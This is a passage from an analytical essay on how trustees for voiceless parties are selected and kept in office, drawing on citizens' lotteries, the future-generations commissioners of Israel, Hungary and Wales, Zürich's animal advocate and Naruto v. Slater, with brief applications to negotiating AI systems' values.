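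People's choices also seem to depend on whose descendants they imagine. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two preregistered studies, with about 3,200 participants, that used the same game but varied who would benefit. People chose more sustainably when the next players belonged to their own group, and more selfishly when they belonged to another. This held for arbitrary groups and for nationality (Japanese and Chinese). A trustee drawn in one country may therefore speak mainly for that country's descendants. If the pattern extends to other species, trustees may also give less weight to animals' interests, but these experiments did not test that.

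### Residents of Yahaba and Uji

Several Japanese towns have tried the method with residents. In Yahaba, in the north of Japan's main island, some residents spoke for the present and others for the future, and the two sides worked towards a shared plan for the town. Six months later, those who had represented the future told researchers they had been able to "grasp the big picture" and reconcile the two sets of interests, according to Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design*. They were also pleased with what they saw as progress.

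The Intergenerational Foundation describes a similar case in Uji, a city of 180,000 people near Kyoto, whose post-war meeting halls had become too expensive to run. One resident in a group of four insisted on keeping them. A month later the residents met again to look at the present from the future's point of view, and the people with strong opinions found their position short-sighted. The group proposed holding meetings in empty classrooms at the elementary school.

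These accounts come from people who favour the method, and the Uji story has no comparison group. The resident might have changed their mind after a month anyway. The accounts are also better evidence about the effects of the role than about the effects of choosing people by lot, since volunteers might respond to the role in the same way, or more strongly.

Nakagawa and Saijo (2020), in *Can Individuals Caring Little about Future Generations Serve As Their Representatives?*, go further and propose that the role itself can produce concern. In their model, people who deliberate as members of a future generation come to experience its perspective, and that experience motivates them. If that is right, an organiser needn't look for people who already care, which would remove the main objection to choosing a trustee by lot. The ten unpersuaded representatives in Kochi suggest that the role doesn't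 produce concern in everyone, at least within ten minutes.

### Filling a panel by civic lottery

In a civic lottery for a citizens' assembly, the organiser usually invites randomly chosen people, then selects a panel from those who volunteer so that it resembles the population in age, sex, region and so on. Experts then usually brief the panel by giving evidence and answering questions.

Real assemblies vary in how they balance their membership. According to Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme's *The Green Case for a Randomly Selected Chamber* (2021), France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, aimed to match the age structure of the population. Dimitri Courant reports in a chapter of Gastil and Wright's *Legislature by Lot* (2019) that the Belgian G1000 reserved 10% of its seats for homeless people and undocumented immigrants.

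The lottery determines only who is invited, and those people then decide whether to take part. People of higher social and economic status are more likely to accept, as Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme note, and young people are less likely to. Quotas can correct only for characteristics that the organiser records.

Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 (10%) give great weight to farmed animals, and 360 (4%) of the other 9,000 volunteer. If the subject attracts those 1,000 people and 10% of them volunteer, they make up 100 of the 460 volunteers, or 22%. If they expect to be ignored and only 2% volunteer, they make up 20 of 380, or 5%. The organiser could balance either pool perfectly by age, sex and region without noticing that people who give great weight to farmed animals were over-represented or under-represented.

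Revel (2023), in *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?*, considers three responses to self-selection. If service is made compulsory, someone has to show that people have a moral duty to serve. Setting quotas means giving up equal chances for everyone, so the organiser needs another standard of fairness. An organiser who ignores the problem should explain why equal chances matter more than a diverse panel.

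Courant favours making service compulsory, as it is for trial juries. He argues that we would be suspicious of a jury of volunteers because we would wonder whose interests they served. Compulsory service also brings in people who would otherwise decline because they think themselves unworthy of a seat.

This argument against volunteers is weaker when the panel is a trustee. Volunteers make a panel less representative of the public, but a trustee for animals isn't meant to be representative, since the public already has its own delegates in the negotiation. A panel that mirrored public opinion would give animals about as much weight as people already do, unless the role or the briefing changed the members' minds. Some self-selection might therefore help if the volunteers were people who cared about animals. The organiser can't rely on that, because livestock farmers also have a strong reason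 to volunteer.

### How often a draw misses a minority

Even if everyone invited agrees to serve, a lottery can leave out a minority by chance. If a share p of the population holds some view, the probability that a random panel of n people includes nobody who holds it is (1 − p)^n, and the probability that it includes exactly one is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1).

If 10% of the population gives great weight to farmed animals, the chance that a panel of 30 drawn by lot includes none of them is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The chance that it includes exactly one is 30 × 0.1 × 0.9^29, or about 14%, and she may have nobody to second her proposals. So about 18% of draws include at most one such person.

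| Size of panel | Chance of no member from the 10% | Chance of at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 12 | 28% | 66% |
| 30 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 0.03% |

The first row shows the problem with drawing a single trustee from the whole population. Nine times out of ten, she would not give great weight to the animals she spoke for. Self-selection can also leave larger panels without anyone who does. If only 5% of volunteers gave animals great weight, as in the pessimistic example above, a panel of 30 would include none of them in about a fifth of draws.

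A larger panel makes it likely that someone will raise the subject, but it doesn't help that person win a vote. A panel of 30 would include three people from the 10% on average, and the chance that this group forms a majority is less than one in a hundred million. If the panel decides by majority, the outcome for animals depends much more on how fully the other 27 or so members take up the role than on whether the draw produced two sympathisers or four.

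### A permanent chamber

Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme want to make the panel permanent. They would add a randomly selected chamber to parliament, or replace the existing upper house with one. Members would serve for two to four years, with a decent salary, training and the right to return to their old jobs. The chamber could send bills back for a second reading, propose amendments and introduce its own bills, but the elected chamber would make the final decision.

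They give four reasons to expect such a chamber to do better on the environment. The one they consider weakest is that it would include more young people. Young people often decline invitations to take part, and environmental concern doesn't simply fall with age. In a 1990 Swiss referendum on nuclear power, 64% of voters under 30 supported abandoning it, compared with 32% of those in their fifties and 46% of those over 60.

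They put more trust in the other three. A more varied group notices more aspects of a problem, members who can't seek re-election can look further ahead, and people who have raised no campaign money have no obligations to donors. They cite a 1996 jury on waste in Hertfordshire as evidence that deliberation moves people the right way, because its members came to put a much higher priority on producing less waste. In Vermont, participants in a deliberative poll on energy improved their scores on factual questions by 39.5% and attached more importance to renewable sources.

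In these cases the participants would themselves breathe the air and live near the landfill. It is less clear that deliberation would do as much for people in 2150, and the proposed chamber does not require its members to speak for them. The Kochi evidence suggests that this omission matters, because ordinary students who received no such instruction mostly chose the selfish option, even though they had time to discuss it.

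As the proposal notes, chance will miss small groups. Inuit communities in the Canadian Arctic are among those most affected by climate change, but make up less than 1% of the country's population. Even at a full 1%, a chamber of 100 would include none of them in 37% of draws. Since proportional quotas might not guarantee them a seat either, the chamber would hold public hearings for those affected. Future people and animals can't attend a hearing, so someone would have to appoint a trustee to speak for them there, which again raises the question of how to choose that trustee.

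A legislature could instead reserve seats for representatives of animals, choose them by lot, and give them a written duty to act only for animals. This would supply the mandate the general chamber lacks, though the representatives, like any human trustee for animals, would have to rely mostly on scientists. Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme also call a worldwide chamber with significant powers utopian, which is a problem for negotiating the values of AI systems with users in most countries.

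### Juries and vetted pools

A lottery can also select electors. Courant describes how French soldiers drawn by lot elect the members of the High Council of Military Function from among themselves. A jury that appoints a trustee would work in much the same way, except that the candidates could come from outside the jury.

Having jurors choose the trustee seems the most promising use of the lottery for voiceless parties. The jurors don't have to understand animal welfare science or AI training. They only have to judge who does and who can be trusted, and they can question the candidates at length. They could disband after a week, which would leave lobbyists little time to influence them. A new jury could review the trustee's record every few years, so she would answer to people she couldn't court in advance. But the jurors can choose only from the candidates they are given, so whoever nominates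 the candidates holds much of the power.

Screening candidates before the draw is another way to avoid unsuitable trustees. Applicants to California's Citizens Redistricting Commission must meet qualifications set by the state auditor before they can enter its lottery. A trustee for animals might likewise come from a pool of vets and experienced advocates. Courant's objection to qualifying tests applies here, because people at the top who can't pick their favourites directly can write a test their favourites will pass.

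### Who sets the question and briefs the panel

Supporters of sortition often argue that a lottery can't be captured, which is nearly true of the draw itself if someone independent checks it. But once chosen, the members may be easier to capture than politicians are, as Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme admit. They arrive without fixed opinions, promises to voters or a party line, which makes them good listeners but also leaves them open to persuasion by lobbyists.

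The organiser has more influence still, because she decides what the panel discusses and whom it hears. A panel asked "Which welfare standards should the AI recommend to poultry farmers?" has to assume that the AI will help run poultry farms. OpenAI chose all the prompts in its public consultation, so even a panel chosen by a perfect lottery would have had to answer the same ones. Expert witnesses matter even more when the subject is technical. Most people who know how a given clause will affect a model work for its developer, which is a party to the negotiation.

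Under the proposed safeguards, the randomly selected chamber would control its own agenda. A steering committee, including some of the chamber's members and elected politicians from different parties, would organise its hearings. Lay people who hear from a wide enough range of experts have proved able to criticise scientific evidence and even to question how it was produced. A trustee panel in an AI value negotiation could also have a budget to hire its own technical advisers and the right to rewrite the question it is given.

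Members would also hold some of their meetings in small groups, which would publish transcripts without names so that lobbyists couldn't tell who had said what. This would protect members from pressure, but it is a drawback when they serve as trustees, because outsiders couldn't see which members had stopped speaking for the voiceless party.

The members also have to convince everyone who was not drawn that the panel is legitimate. In a French poll, 60% of respondents considered the climate convention legitimate, but only 16% considered it entirely so, even though its recommendations were popular. Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme expect suspicion to grow if members come to think differently from the public, since people may accuse the experts of manipulating the members. A panel that speaks for animals or future people will almost have to think differently from the public if it does its job.

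Their last safeguard is to keep the chamber weak, since they expect lobbyists to spend less effort on a body that doesn't make the final decision. But lobbyists then turn to the people who do make it. When a citizens' jury in New South Wales considered a reform of waste and recycling policy, industry groups lobbied ministers and tried to discredit the jury. The jurors backed the reform anyway, and the new legislature did not enact their recommendations. An advisory panel on an AI's values would be in a similar position if the developer kept control of the final text.

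## Expert commissioners appointed by parliaments and ministers in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Israel, Hungary and Wales each appointed one person with relevant knowledge to speak for future generations, and gave that person an office and a staff. A panel drawn by lot, by contrast, has to learn its subject from scratch, and whoever briefs it can steer it. The three countries used different selection rules, and only the Welsh office still exists in its original form.

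### A judge inside the Knesset

The Knesset created its Commissioner for Future Generations by law in March 2001. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016) includes an English translation of the law. Candidates had to stay out of politics for two years and needed a degree and five years' experience in fields that the law treated as relevant to the future. The law listed twelve such fields, including health, demography, technology and law, and a Knesset committee could add more.

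A public committee of six nominated at least two candidates, each with at least four votes. The Speaker then appointed one of them with the agreement of the Knesset's House Committee. The term was five years, and the Speaker could renew it.

The Speaker formally appointed the six nominators, but the law left him almost no choice about who they were. Three were chairs of Knesset committees, and the other three were academics picked by the House Committee. The House Committee also supplied the nominators' chairman and had to approve the final appointment. Politicians and academics had three votes each, so neither group could nominate anyone without at least one vote from the other, but this check was weaker because politicians had picked the academics.

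Shlomo Shoham, Israel's only commissioner for future generations, was a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's Constitution, Law and Justice Committee. He knew how laws are made, which probably helps more in stopping a bad bill than a doctorate in demography would.

The Knesset had to send Shoham every bill. Its committees had to invite him to discuss any he thought especially relevant to future generations, and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. The political scientist Graham Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, considers this his most significant power because it let him delay legislation. Shoham wrote that he rarely used it, and then only behind the scenes, because delays risked antagonising everyone. According to Rose, he reviewed or initiated dozens of bills on subjects such as preventive healthcare, budgeting and the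 coastline. He also helped prepare a compulsory pension law after mistaken forecasts had left the pension funds in deficit.

When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him. Members complained about the office's cost and its authority to interfere in their work. According to FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), one member objected that the office had failed to separate giving facts and a range of opinions from deciding what was morally good or bad. The law stayed in force, but the post stayed empty until the Knesset abolished the office in 2010. That date comes from Lasky, Raz and colleagues' *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021), which proposed reviving the office.

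### From Hungarian ombudsman to deputy

In Hungary, members of parliament elected the commissioner. The post dates from 2008, and Sándor Fülöp was the only person to hold it in its original form. He could investigate citizens' complaints, challenge laws in the constitutional court or the supreme court, and suspend administrative decisions that he thought violated the constitutional duty to protect the environment for future generations. He never suspended a decision, partly because his staff was small and partly because he thought doing so would turn his office from an overseer into a governing body.

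His office received more than 200 substantive complaints a year, which largely set its agenda. "We did not want to project our own vision", he told Smith. The office concentrated on the environment, a narrower remit than that of its Israeli counterpart. Smith's earlier report, *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015), says that the Israeli office relied too heavily on its commissioner's personality for legitimacy, whereas the Hungarian office relied on scientific and legal competence.

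The Hungarian commissioner also lost power despite being competent. In 2011 the dominant Fidesz party adopted a new constitution that removed many checks on the government, and it made the commissioner a deputy of the general ombudsman. The deputy has a tiny staff and needs the ombudsman's agreement to investigate or give an opinion. According to Smith, Fülöp was vulnerable because he had opposed wealthy supporters of the government in prominent cases. The government seems to have kept a weaker version of the office because it had come to see the protection of future generations in nationalist terms.

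The two Hungarian offices are the only ones in Rose's survey with a place in a constitution. This normally makes an office hard to abolish, but it offers little protection against a majority large enough to write a new constitution.

### Welsh ministers and their shortlists

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh ministers to appoint a commissioner for a single seven-year term. They have done so twice, in different ways.

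Forty-two people applied to be Future Generations Commissioner in 2015, according to the Welsh Government's *Recruitment of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2019). Four members of the Welsh Assembly (now the Senedd) and one independent member assessed the candidates, and a civil servant chaired the panel but did not assess anyone. The assessors shortlisted six people, interviewed the five who remained after one withdrew, and sent a single name to ministers, who appointed Sophie Howe.

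The Welsh commissioner can't delay bills. Her job was to advise and monitor the Welsh Government and 43 other public bodies, and she did so by making explicit claims about future generations. Her 2020 report set out what housing, mental health services and public procurement should look like, under the repeated heading "What Future Generations Need".

The Senedd's *Pre-appointment hearing* (2022) describes how her successor was chosen in 2022. A panel considered 55 applications after officials had flagged those that deserved a closer look. Ten candidates each led a half-hour discussion with people from a leadership academy for future generations, and the panel then interviewed them. It judged five suitable, and the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, preferred Derek Walker. A Senedd committee questioned Walker, the only candidate left by then, and saw no reason not to endorse him, though one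 member disagreed. The committee added that the exercise had raised broader questions about how transparent and effective such hearings are.

A cross-party Senedd panel rejected 50 of the 55 applicants for Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, and the First Minister chose Derek Walker from the remaining five. Drakeford (2022) announced, "I have appointed Derek Walker", but the commissioner's office stated in a press release that the panel had selected him. In 2015 ministers had received only one name, so the power to choose between suitable candidates moved from the panel to the First Minister under the same Act.

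Walker had spent 12 years running Cwmpas, an agency that supports co-operatives. Before that he worked for the Big Lottery Fund, the Wales Trades Union Congress and the gay rights charity Stonewall Cymru, where he was the first employee. This is a looser kind of expertise than the Israeli law required. Wales had advertised for someone who could inspire, support and convene people, which suits an office that works mainly by persuasion. According to a document from the time of his selection, quoted by Nation.Cymru, he "has never taken a high profile in any campaign", which a cautious government might see as an advantage. Walker started work in March 2023 and his term runs until 2030. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales website still lists him as commissioner.

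### Rose's 25 bodies

Rose searched for similar bodies in all 84 countries and territories that the American organisation Freedom House rated "free" in 2022, and found 25, of which 16 still existed. He relied mainly on legal documents and the bodies' own publications in English, French or German. To count, a body needed people in office and regular access to government or parliament on more than one area of policy. It also had to give the interests of future people at least as much weight as those of present people. He included only national bodies, except in Wales.

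He sorted them by who may be a member.

| Type | Typical members | Found | Still existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | Experts such as scientists and lawyers, usually barred from posts in government or parliament | 9 | 4 |
| Internal advisory or coordinating body | Members of parliament or officials | 6 | 4 |
| Stakeholder council | Representatives of businesses, unions, environmental groups and others | 10 | 8 |

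The Israeli, Hungarian and Welsh commissioners are all guardians, the type with the worst record. Rose suggests that stakeholder councils, such as Belgium's, may last longer because their members come from different sectors of society. Presumably unions and employers would object if a government closed one.

The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, though. Seven of the 19 guardians and stakeholder councils have closed. If the closures had been spread at random across the 19 bodies, four or fewer of the nine guardians would have survived about 13% of the time. The result also depends on Rose's decision to count the Hungarian commissioner and the deputy who replaced him as two bodies, one closed and one surviving, and to count two successive Welsh commissioners the same way. If each pair counts as one office, four of seven guardians survive, although the Hungarian one is much weaker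 than it was.

We would learn little about appointment even from a larger sample sorted this way. The categories record who is eligible but not who appoints them, so a commissioner appointed by a Speaker is grouped with one appointed by ministers. Guardians also tend to have more powers than the other types, and only guardians could delay a bill, take a case to court or demand undisclosed information. A guardian may close because of how its members were chosen, because its powers made it a nuisance, or because the government changed.

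The Israeli and Hungarian commissioners had the most instruments of the 25 bodies, and both lost their posts amid political quarrels and changes of government. Rose suggests that politicians may see such strong guardians as rivals. But the four bodies with the least formal capacity have also closed, perhaps because nobody would miss them. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* that most such offices now rely on advocacy, reporting and bringing people together, and that few have any binding authority. Survival is also a poor measure of success, since a council that never inconveniences anyone could easily last for decades.

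### What an expert can and can't settle

According to the notes to the Israeli law, legislators find it hard to foresee what a law will do in a few years, let alone in a generation or two, and politicians may leave a problem for the next government. An expert trained to trace such effects can warn them in time. Knowledge also gives a trustee some authority with people who don't share her loyalties. A finance minister may not care about workers in 2060, but he can check her estimate of the pension deficit they will inherit, and he will look foolish if he ignores a correct one.

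The expert also needs protection from the politicians she criticises. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Smith quotes, argues that unelected agencies are the only hope of guarding against electoral motives and vested interests. He thinks elected representatives should appoint these agencies but not be able to dismiss them at will. The historian Pierre Rosanvallon calls the authority of such an office "derivative legitimacy", because an elected parliament created the office by law and can take its powers away.

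Much of what a trustee for the future has to decide isn't a technical matter. An economist can estimate what a pension promise will cost in 2060, but she can't calculate how much today's pensioners ought to give up. Shoham was asked more than once what right he had to speak for the unborn or to decide which policies were good for them. Some religiously orthodox politicians thought his interventions had a secular bias.

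He answered that he was trying to leave future generations the broadest possible range of choices. But Smith points out that people with different religious and political views disagree about what that range should include. A secular Israeli might think that every child needs a scientific education to have real choices. An Orthodox Israeli might reply that a religious community which fails to pass on its way of life has lost the choice that matters most to it. The commissioner's degree doesn't qualify him to settle this disagreement.

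Some theorists would limit the trustee to protecting basic needs, such as clean water. This leaves less to argue about, but people still have to agree on what counts as a basic need and who should pay to meet it. Future people also won't all need the same things. The philosopher Simon Caney warns against adding their interests together, since a good total can hide the appalling lives of some. *Institutional Representation of Future Generations* (Fodor 2013) looked at four national institutions and found that none of them worked with a precise definition of "future generations".

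This disagreement gives more power to whoever appoints the expert. An ecologist, an economist and a doctor could all have met the Israeli requirements, but they would probably have spent their five-year terms on different issues. When the Speaker and the House Committee chose among such candidates, they also chose which of future generations' interests would get the most attention, and they could present the choice as a judgement about qualifications. In a negotiation over an AI's values, a trustee trained in computer security might concentrate on keeping the system under human control, while a historian might worry more that the system would make the opinions of 2026 permanent.

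Appointing several commissioners would help by bringing in more viewpoints. Rosanvallon favours panels over single office-holders, and the political theorist Anja Karnein suggests assigning different people to the near, medium and long term. Smith accepts this benefit but objects that a handful of commissioners would still be socially privileged and have a narrow range of experience.

### Smith's proposal for public participation

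Smith would therefore keep the expert office and build public participation into its regular work. He acknowledges that voters' impatience is one reason for having such an office, but argues that people think differently when they are asked to consider the long term and given time to discuss it. He favours panels drawn by lot, which could decide which issues the office should pursue, judge complaints, or advise it on controversial cases. The commissioner would supply the scientific and legal knowledge, and people from different backgrounds would help make the value judgements.

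The panels need not be purely advisory. Smith mentions Polish mayors who have promised to carry out any recommendation that more than 80% of a citizens' assembly supports. They keep their discretion when support is between 50% and 80%. A commissioner could make a similar promise. But 80% of a panel of living people might agree on something that benefits them at the expense of their descendants. The panel would at least need an explicit instruction to speak for later generations, like the student representatives in Kochi.

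Smith also expects participation to protect the office politically. A commissioner for future generations is sure to make enemies but has few defenders, since the people she serves don't exist yet and most lobby groups have more immediate concerns. If thousands of people had taken part in the office's work, some of them might object when a government tried to close it.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. The Hungarian office was more open to the public than the Israeli one, because it took complaints and preferred to work directly with local communities, but it still lost its independence. Smith replies that the office didn't have enough time to build up support. The Welsh office consulted 1,300 people on its first strategic plan and still exists, but no hostile government has tested it as Fidesz tested the Hungarian one.

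The proposal also leaves the appointment to ministers. They could choose a commissioner who ignores her panels or asks them only easy questions. If the public is to have a say in who speaks for future generations, it needs a part in the selection. The closest Wales has come to this is the half-hour discussions with people from the leadership academy.

### Control by leaving the post empty

The end of the Israeli office shows that the Knesset could remove Shoham by taking no action when his term expired, a form of control that is easy to miss in the rules of appointment. To dismiss him earlier, the Speaker would have needed the agreement of the House Committee and grounds of misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and Shoham would have had the right to a hearing.

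The law set deadlines for appointing a new commissioner. If a commissioner left early, the vacancy had to be filled within 45 days. If he served his full term, as Shoham did, his successor was supposed to be appointed between 90 and 30 days before the term ended, but only "if at all possible". The law set no penalty for missing either deadline. A member of the commissioner's staff could fill in until a successor arrived, but the Speaker had to appoint this substitute too.

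France had already done something similar with its Council for the Rights of Future Generations, founded in 1993. The council lasted about two years in practice, and Rose reports that its seats stayed empty while the document establishing it was still valid. So at least two of the five guardians that closed existed only on paper for a time.

A government can easily silence a trustee by leaving the post empty. To abolish the office, it would have to propose this openly and defend it in a debate, but if it only delays an appointment, it can say that it is still looking for the right person. Future generations can't complain about the delay or ask a court to order an appointment, and there is no trustee to do so for them.

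The prospect of a vacancy can also influence a trustee while she is still in office. Shoham could hope for a second term, which the Speaker had the power to grant. A single term, as in Wales, removes that incentive, but a commissioner who wants the office to continue after she leaves still has a reason not to provoke the people who will appoint her successor. Welsh ministers have a legal duty to appoint someone, which protects the office better than a request would. But they also provide its budget, which was £1.509 million in 2022–23, and a commissioner without money could do little.

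In their 2021 bill, Lasky and colleagues tried to make the nominators of Israel's commissioner more independent, but they did little to prevent the post from being left vacant or to protect the commissioner from dismissal. A retired Supreme Court judge would have chaired a nominating committee of seven. Only three members would have been politicians, and the other four could have outvoted them, since four votes were enough to nominate a candidate. The commissioner would have served a single seven-year term. But the bill set no deadline for filling a vacancy, and a substitute could have served for no more than six months in total. A majority of the Knesset's members could also have removed the commissioner without giving a reason.

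Either of two simple rules would make it harder for an appointing body to control the trustee's office by leaving it vacant. The outgoing trustee could stay until a successor takes office, so that delay would only prolong the term of a trustee the body wanted to replace. Alternatively, the choice could pass to someone else after a fixed number of days, preferably someone with no stake in the outcome.

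An AI value negotiation could go further and forbid the parties to adopt any clause while a trustee's seat is empty. That would work well against a party impatient for an agreement. But if the appointing body preferred the existing rules, it could block every change by never making an appointment. A developer satisfied with its current model specification would be in that position, so the choice of trustee should pass to somebody else before the negotiation has to stop.

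## Organisations that nominate a representative for animals or a river

A government that leaves a trustee's post empty can expect little protest, because nobody has the job of complaining. An organisation that campaigns for the voiceless party and has the right to nominate that party's trustee would notice the vacancy at once, put forward a name and tell the press. Animals and rivers already have campaigning organisations with lawyers, scientists and paying members. But these organisations have interests of their own, and someone must decide which of them may nominate.

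### How Zürich appointed a lawyer for animals

In the late 1980s, campaigners in the Swiss canton of Zürich drew up a popular initiative that would have let animal-protection organisations take part in cruelty cases as a party. On 2 June 1991 the canton's voters approved a milder counter-proposal, with 83% in favour. The organisations would propose a lawyer, and he would take part in their place. Antoine Goetschel, who helped draft the initiative and later became the third holder of the office, told this history in a press statement, TIR's *Amtsverständnis und Ziele des neuen "Rechtsanwalts für Tierschutz in Strafsachen"* (2007). (TIR, the Stiftung für das Tier im Recht, is an animal-law foundation that Goetschel set up in 1995.)

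The press called the lawyer the Tieranwalt, or animal advocate. According to a later statement by the cantonal government, Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Motion (Abschaffung des kantonalen Tieranwaltes)* (2010), the animal-protection organisations proposed him, the government appointed him, and he exercised the rights of an injured party in criminal cases. He belonged to no public authority and took instructions from nobody.

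A person who has been assaulted can ask the court to hear a witness, and can appeal if the prosecutor drops the case. An injured dog needs someone to exercise those rights for it, and the owner, who would normally do so, is often the accused. Owners commit most of the offences, according to Goetschel (2008) in *99 Tage Tieranwalt*, his report on his first 99 days in office. The advocate could therefore request witnesses and expert opinions, question the accused, and challenge a decision to drop a case or a penalty he thought too low.

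Goetschel could do all this only if he knew that a case existed. Kanton Zürich's *Kantonale Tierschutzverordnung* (1992) therefore required prosecutors to tell him when they opened an investigation, invite him to hearings and send him their decisions. But Goetschel reported that he sometimes first heard of a case when the decision to drop it arrived, which left him only the short appeal period to obtain the files and decide whether to appeal.

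In one case from those 99 days, police found a dog in such a bad state that the animal hospital soon put it down. The authority dropped the case, reasoning that the breed's thick, shaggy coat could have hidden the dog's starvation from the people caring for it. Only the advocate and the canton's veterinary office had the right to object to such a decision on the animal's behalf.

### An association that nominated its co-president

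The law gave "the animal-protection organisations" the right to nominate the advocate but did not name any. In practice, an umbrella association, Koordination Kantonaler Tierschutz (KKT), proposed candidates to the government. The first advocate, Bruno Trinkler, had been the canton's leading public prosecutor. After he died, KKT proposed Markus Raess, who served for 14 years.

Goetschel took over in November 2007. Asked in an interview why Raess was leaving, he said that KKT now wanted a different kind of advocate (Aargauer Zeitung, *Steht der Tieranwalt vor dem Aus*, 2007). Maise (2007) reported in *Härtere Strafen für Tierquäler* that Goetschel promised "animal protection with bite" and intended to run the office more aggressively than Raess had. He had been KKT's co-president until he took office, according to a CV published by TIR.

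Formally, KKT could only suggest a candidate, and the government made the decision. But when KKT wanted a more combative advocate, one of its own leaders got the post. An advocate who hoped for another term presumably had to stay on good terms with the association, much as Israel's commissioner had to with the Speaker of the Knesset.

Goetschel was a suitable choice. He had advised both of his predecessors, and TIR had built a database of Swiss cruelty cases that he used to show prosecutors how others had punished similar offences. He had at first thought the job should go to someone better qualified, such as a prosecutor. He gave up running TIR when he became advocate, but TIR's *Interview mit Dr. iur. Antoine F. Goetschel* (2009) describes him as a member of its board.

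### Caseload and penalties

Goetschel handled about 150 to 180 cases a year. TIR's *Medienkonferenz* (2009) compared Zürich with the rest of Switzerland, mostly using figures for 2008. For more serious offences, Swiss courts set a financial penalty as a number of daily units, whose size depends on the offender's income.

| | Switzerland | Zürich |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 10,000 residents | 0.92 | 1.43 |
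| Share of proceedings dropped | 32% | 24% |
| Average number of daily units, more serious offences | 35 | 46 |
| Average fine, minor offences | 439 francs | 532 francs |

Zürich leads in every row of the table. Some cantons had almost no prosecutions. Glarus and Valais reported one case each. TIR sees this as a failure of enforcement, which is plausible, since people in those cantons are unlikely to treat animals so much better than people elsewhere do.

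The figures come from an advocacy foundation that wanted other cantons to copy the office, and the advocate himself presented some of them. They also don't show that he caused the difference, because Zürich was already prosecuting more than its share of cases before it had an advocate. It had 345 of the 778 cases reported in Switzerland between 1982 and 1994 (44%), and the office didn't exist for most of that period. Other cantons later caught up somewhat, and in 2008 Zürich had 27% of the cases and about 17% of the population.

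In mid-2000 the canton of St. Gallen gave the same powers, party rights in cruelty cases, to the government department responsible for animal protection (TIR, 2004). The canton reported 9 cases in 1999, 67 in 2001 and 158 in 2003. By 2008 it had 2.99 cases per 10,000 residents, about twice Zürich's rate. An official with the right to intervene apparently increased prosecutions as much as a lawyer nominated by campaigners did.

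The advocate may have made more difference to sentencing. He helped the canton's chief prosecutors write their recommended penalties for cruelty, and TIR claims that the authorities usually adopted the minimum penalties he asked for. For example, one person who neglected 149 cats received a penalty of 90 daily units of 30 francs each, plus a fine of 800 francs, well above the recommendation. A civil servant might have pushed less hard. But after his first 99 days, Goetschel complained that fines in his cases averaged 520 francs, only 62 more than the national average for 2006.

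His mandate also determined which animals he helped. Of the 145 cases in his report on those 99 days, 90 involved dogs and only 21 involved farm animals. The list includes ferrets, iguanas and one fish, but no hens. He could act only when somebody was suspected of breaking the law, so he had no say over legal farming practices that hurt animals. A trustee in a negotiation over an AI's values would need a much wider mandate, because the parties would be arguing over what the rules should be.

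### The vote of March 2010 and the end of the office

Campaigners then tried to extend the office to every canton through a national initiative. In *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* (Ellner, 2010), Goetschel says he warned them, "You risk getting the animal advocate abolished". The Swiss government recommended a No vote, arguing that existing laws were sufficient. Two weeks before ABC13 reported on the campaign, Zürich prosecutors accused an angler of torturing a large pike because he took about ten minutes to land it. The case drew Goetschel into the debate in his official capacity.

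Every canton rejected the initiative on 7 March 2010, with 1,605,141 people voting No and 671,731 voting Yes, according to Bundesrat's *Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung*. Even in Zürich, which had had an advocate for 18 years, only 36.5% voted Yes. This doesn't prove that people in Zürich had turned against their own advocate, since the initiative would have required all the other cantons to have one too. But the next day, three members of the cantonal parliament demanded that the office be closed.

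The advocate's post was already at risk for another reason. Switzerland was replacing its 26 cantonal codes of criminal procedure with a single federal code, which would take effect on 1 January 2011. The new code let cantons give party rights to public authorities, but only to those that were part of the state or under its supervision. The advocate didn't qualify because he was independent of the government, and that independence had been a large part of his value.

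On 10 May 2010 the cantonal parliament changed the law so that only the responsible department would have party rights. Ellner writes that the members abolished the advocate without noticing. The cantonal government said they had presumably acted deliberately, because they had the motion to close the office in front of them when they voted.

The national vote probably gets too much blame. Three years earlier, NZZ's *Keinen Platz für den Rechtsanwalt der Tiere* (2007) had reported that the draft federal code did not allow for an advocate like Zürich's. A national Yes might have forced parliament to change that, but after the heavy defeat few politicians had a reason to try.

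The veterinary office took over the work and planned to have a staff lawyer spend 40% of a full-time post on it, compared with about 50% for the advocate. Prosecutions continued, and in 2021 Zürich had 312 cases, more than any other canton. But it now had fewer per head than the cantonal average (1.99 per 10,000 residents against 2.55), according to TIR's *Analyse Schweizer Tierschutzstrafpraxis 2021*. TIR notes that Zürich has few dogs and farm animals for its population, so the lower rate doesn't show that officials are less diligent than the advocate was.

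### Naruto v. Slater and an organisation that appointed itself

In Zürich, the organisations needed the government's agreement before anyone could speak for an animal. American courts let a "next friend" sue for someone who can't bring a case in person, such as a small child, and nobody has to nominate the friend beforehand. In 2015 the animal-rights organisation PETA (People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals) sued under this rule on behalf of a crested macaque it called Naruto. The monkey had taken pictures of himself with a camera belonging to the photographer David Slater. PETA claimed that Naruto owned the copyright and that Slater had infringed it by publishing the pictures.

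PETA began the case together with Antje Engelhardt, a primatologist who had studied these macaques for years. She was the only next friend who knew the animals, and she withdrew during the appeal.

A next friend must show that the person represented can't go to court alone, and that the friend has a significant relationship with that person and is truly dedicated to their interests. In *Naruto v. Slater* (April 2018), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found that PETA failed the second requirement, because it didn't claim a closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. The court added that the law doesn't let next friends act for animals unless Congress authorises it. Following an earlier precedent, it still considered Naruto's own claim, but rejected it because the Copyright Act doesn't allow animals to sue.

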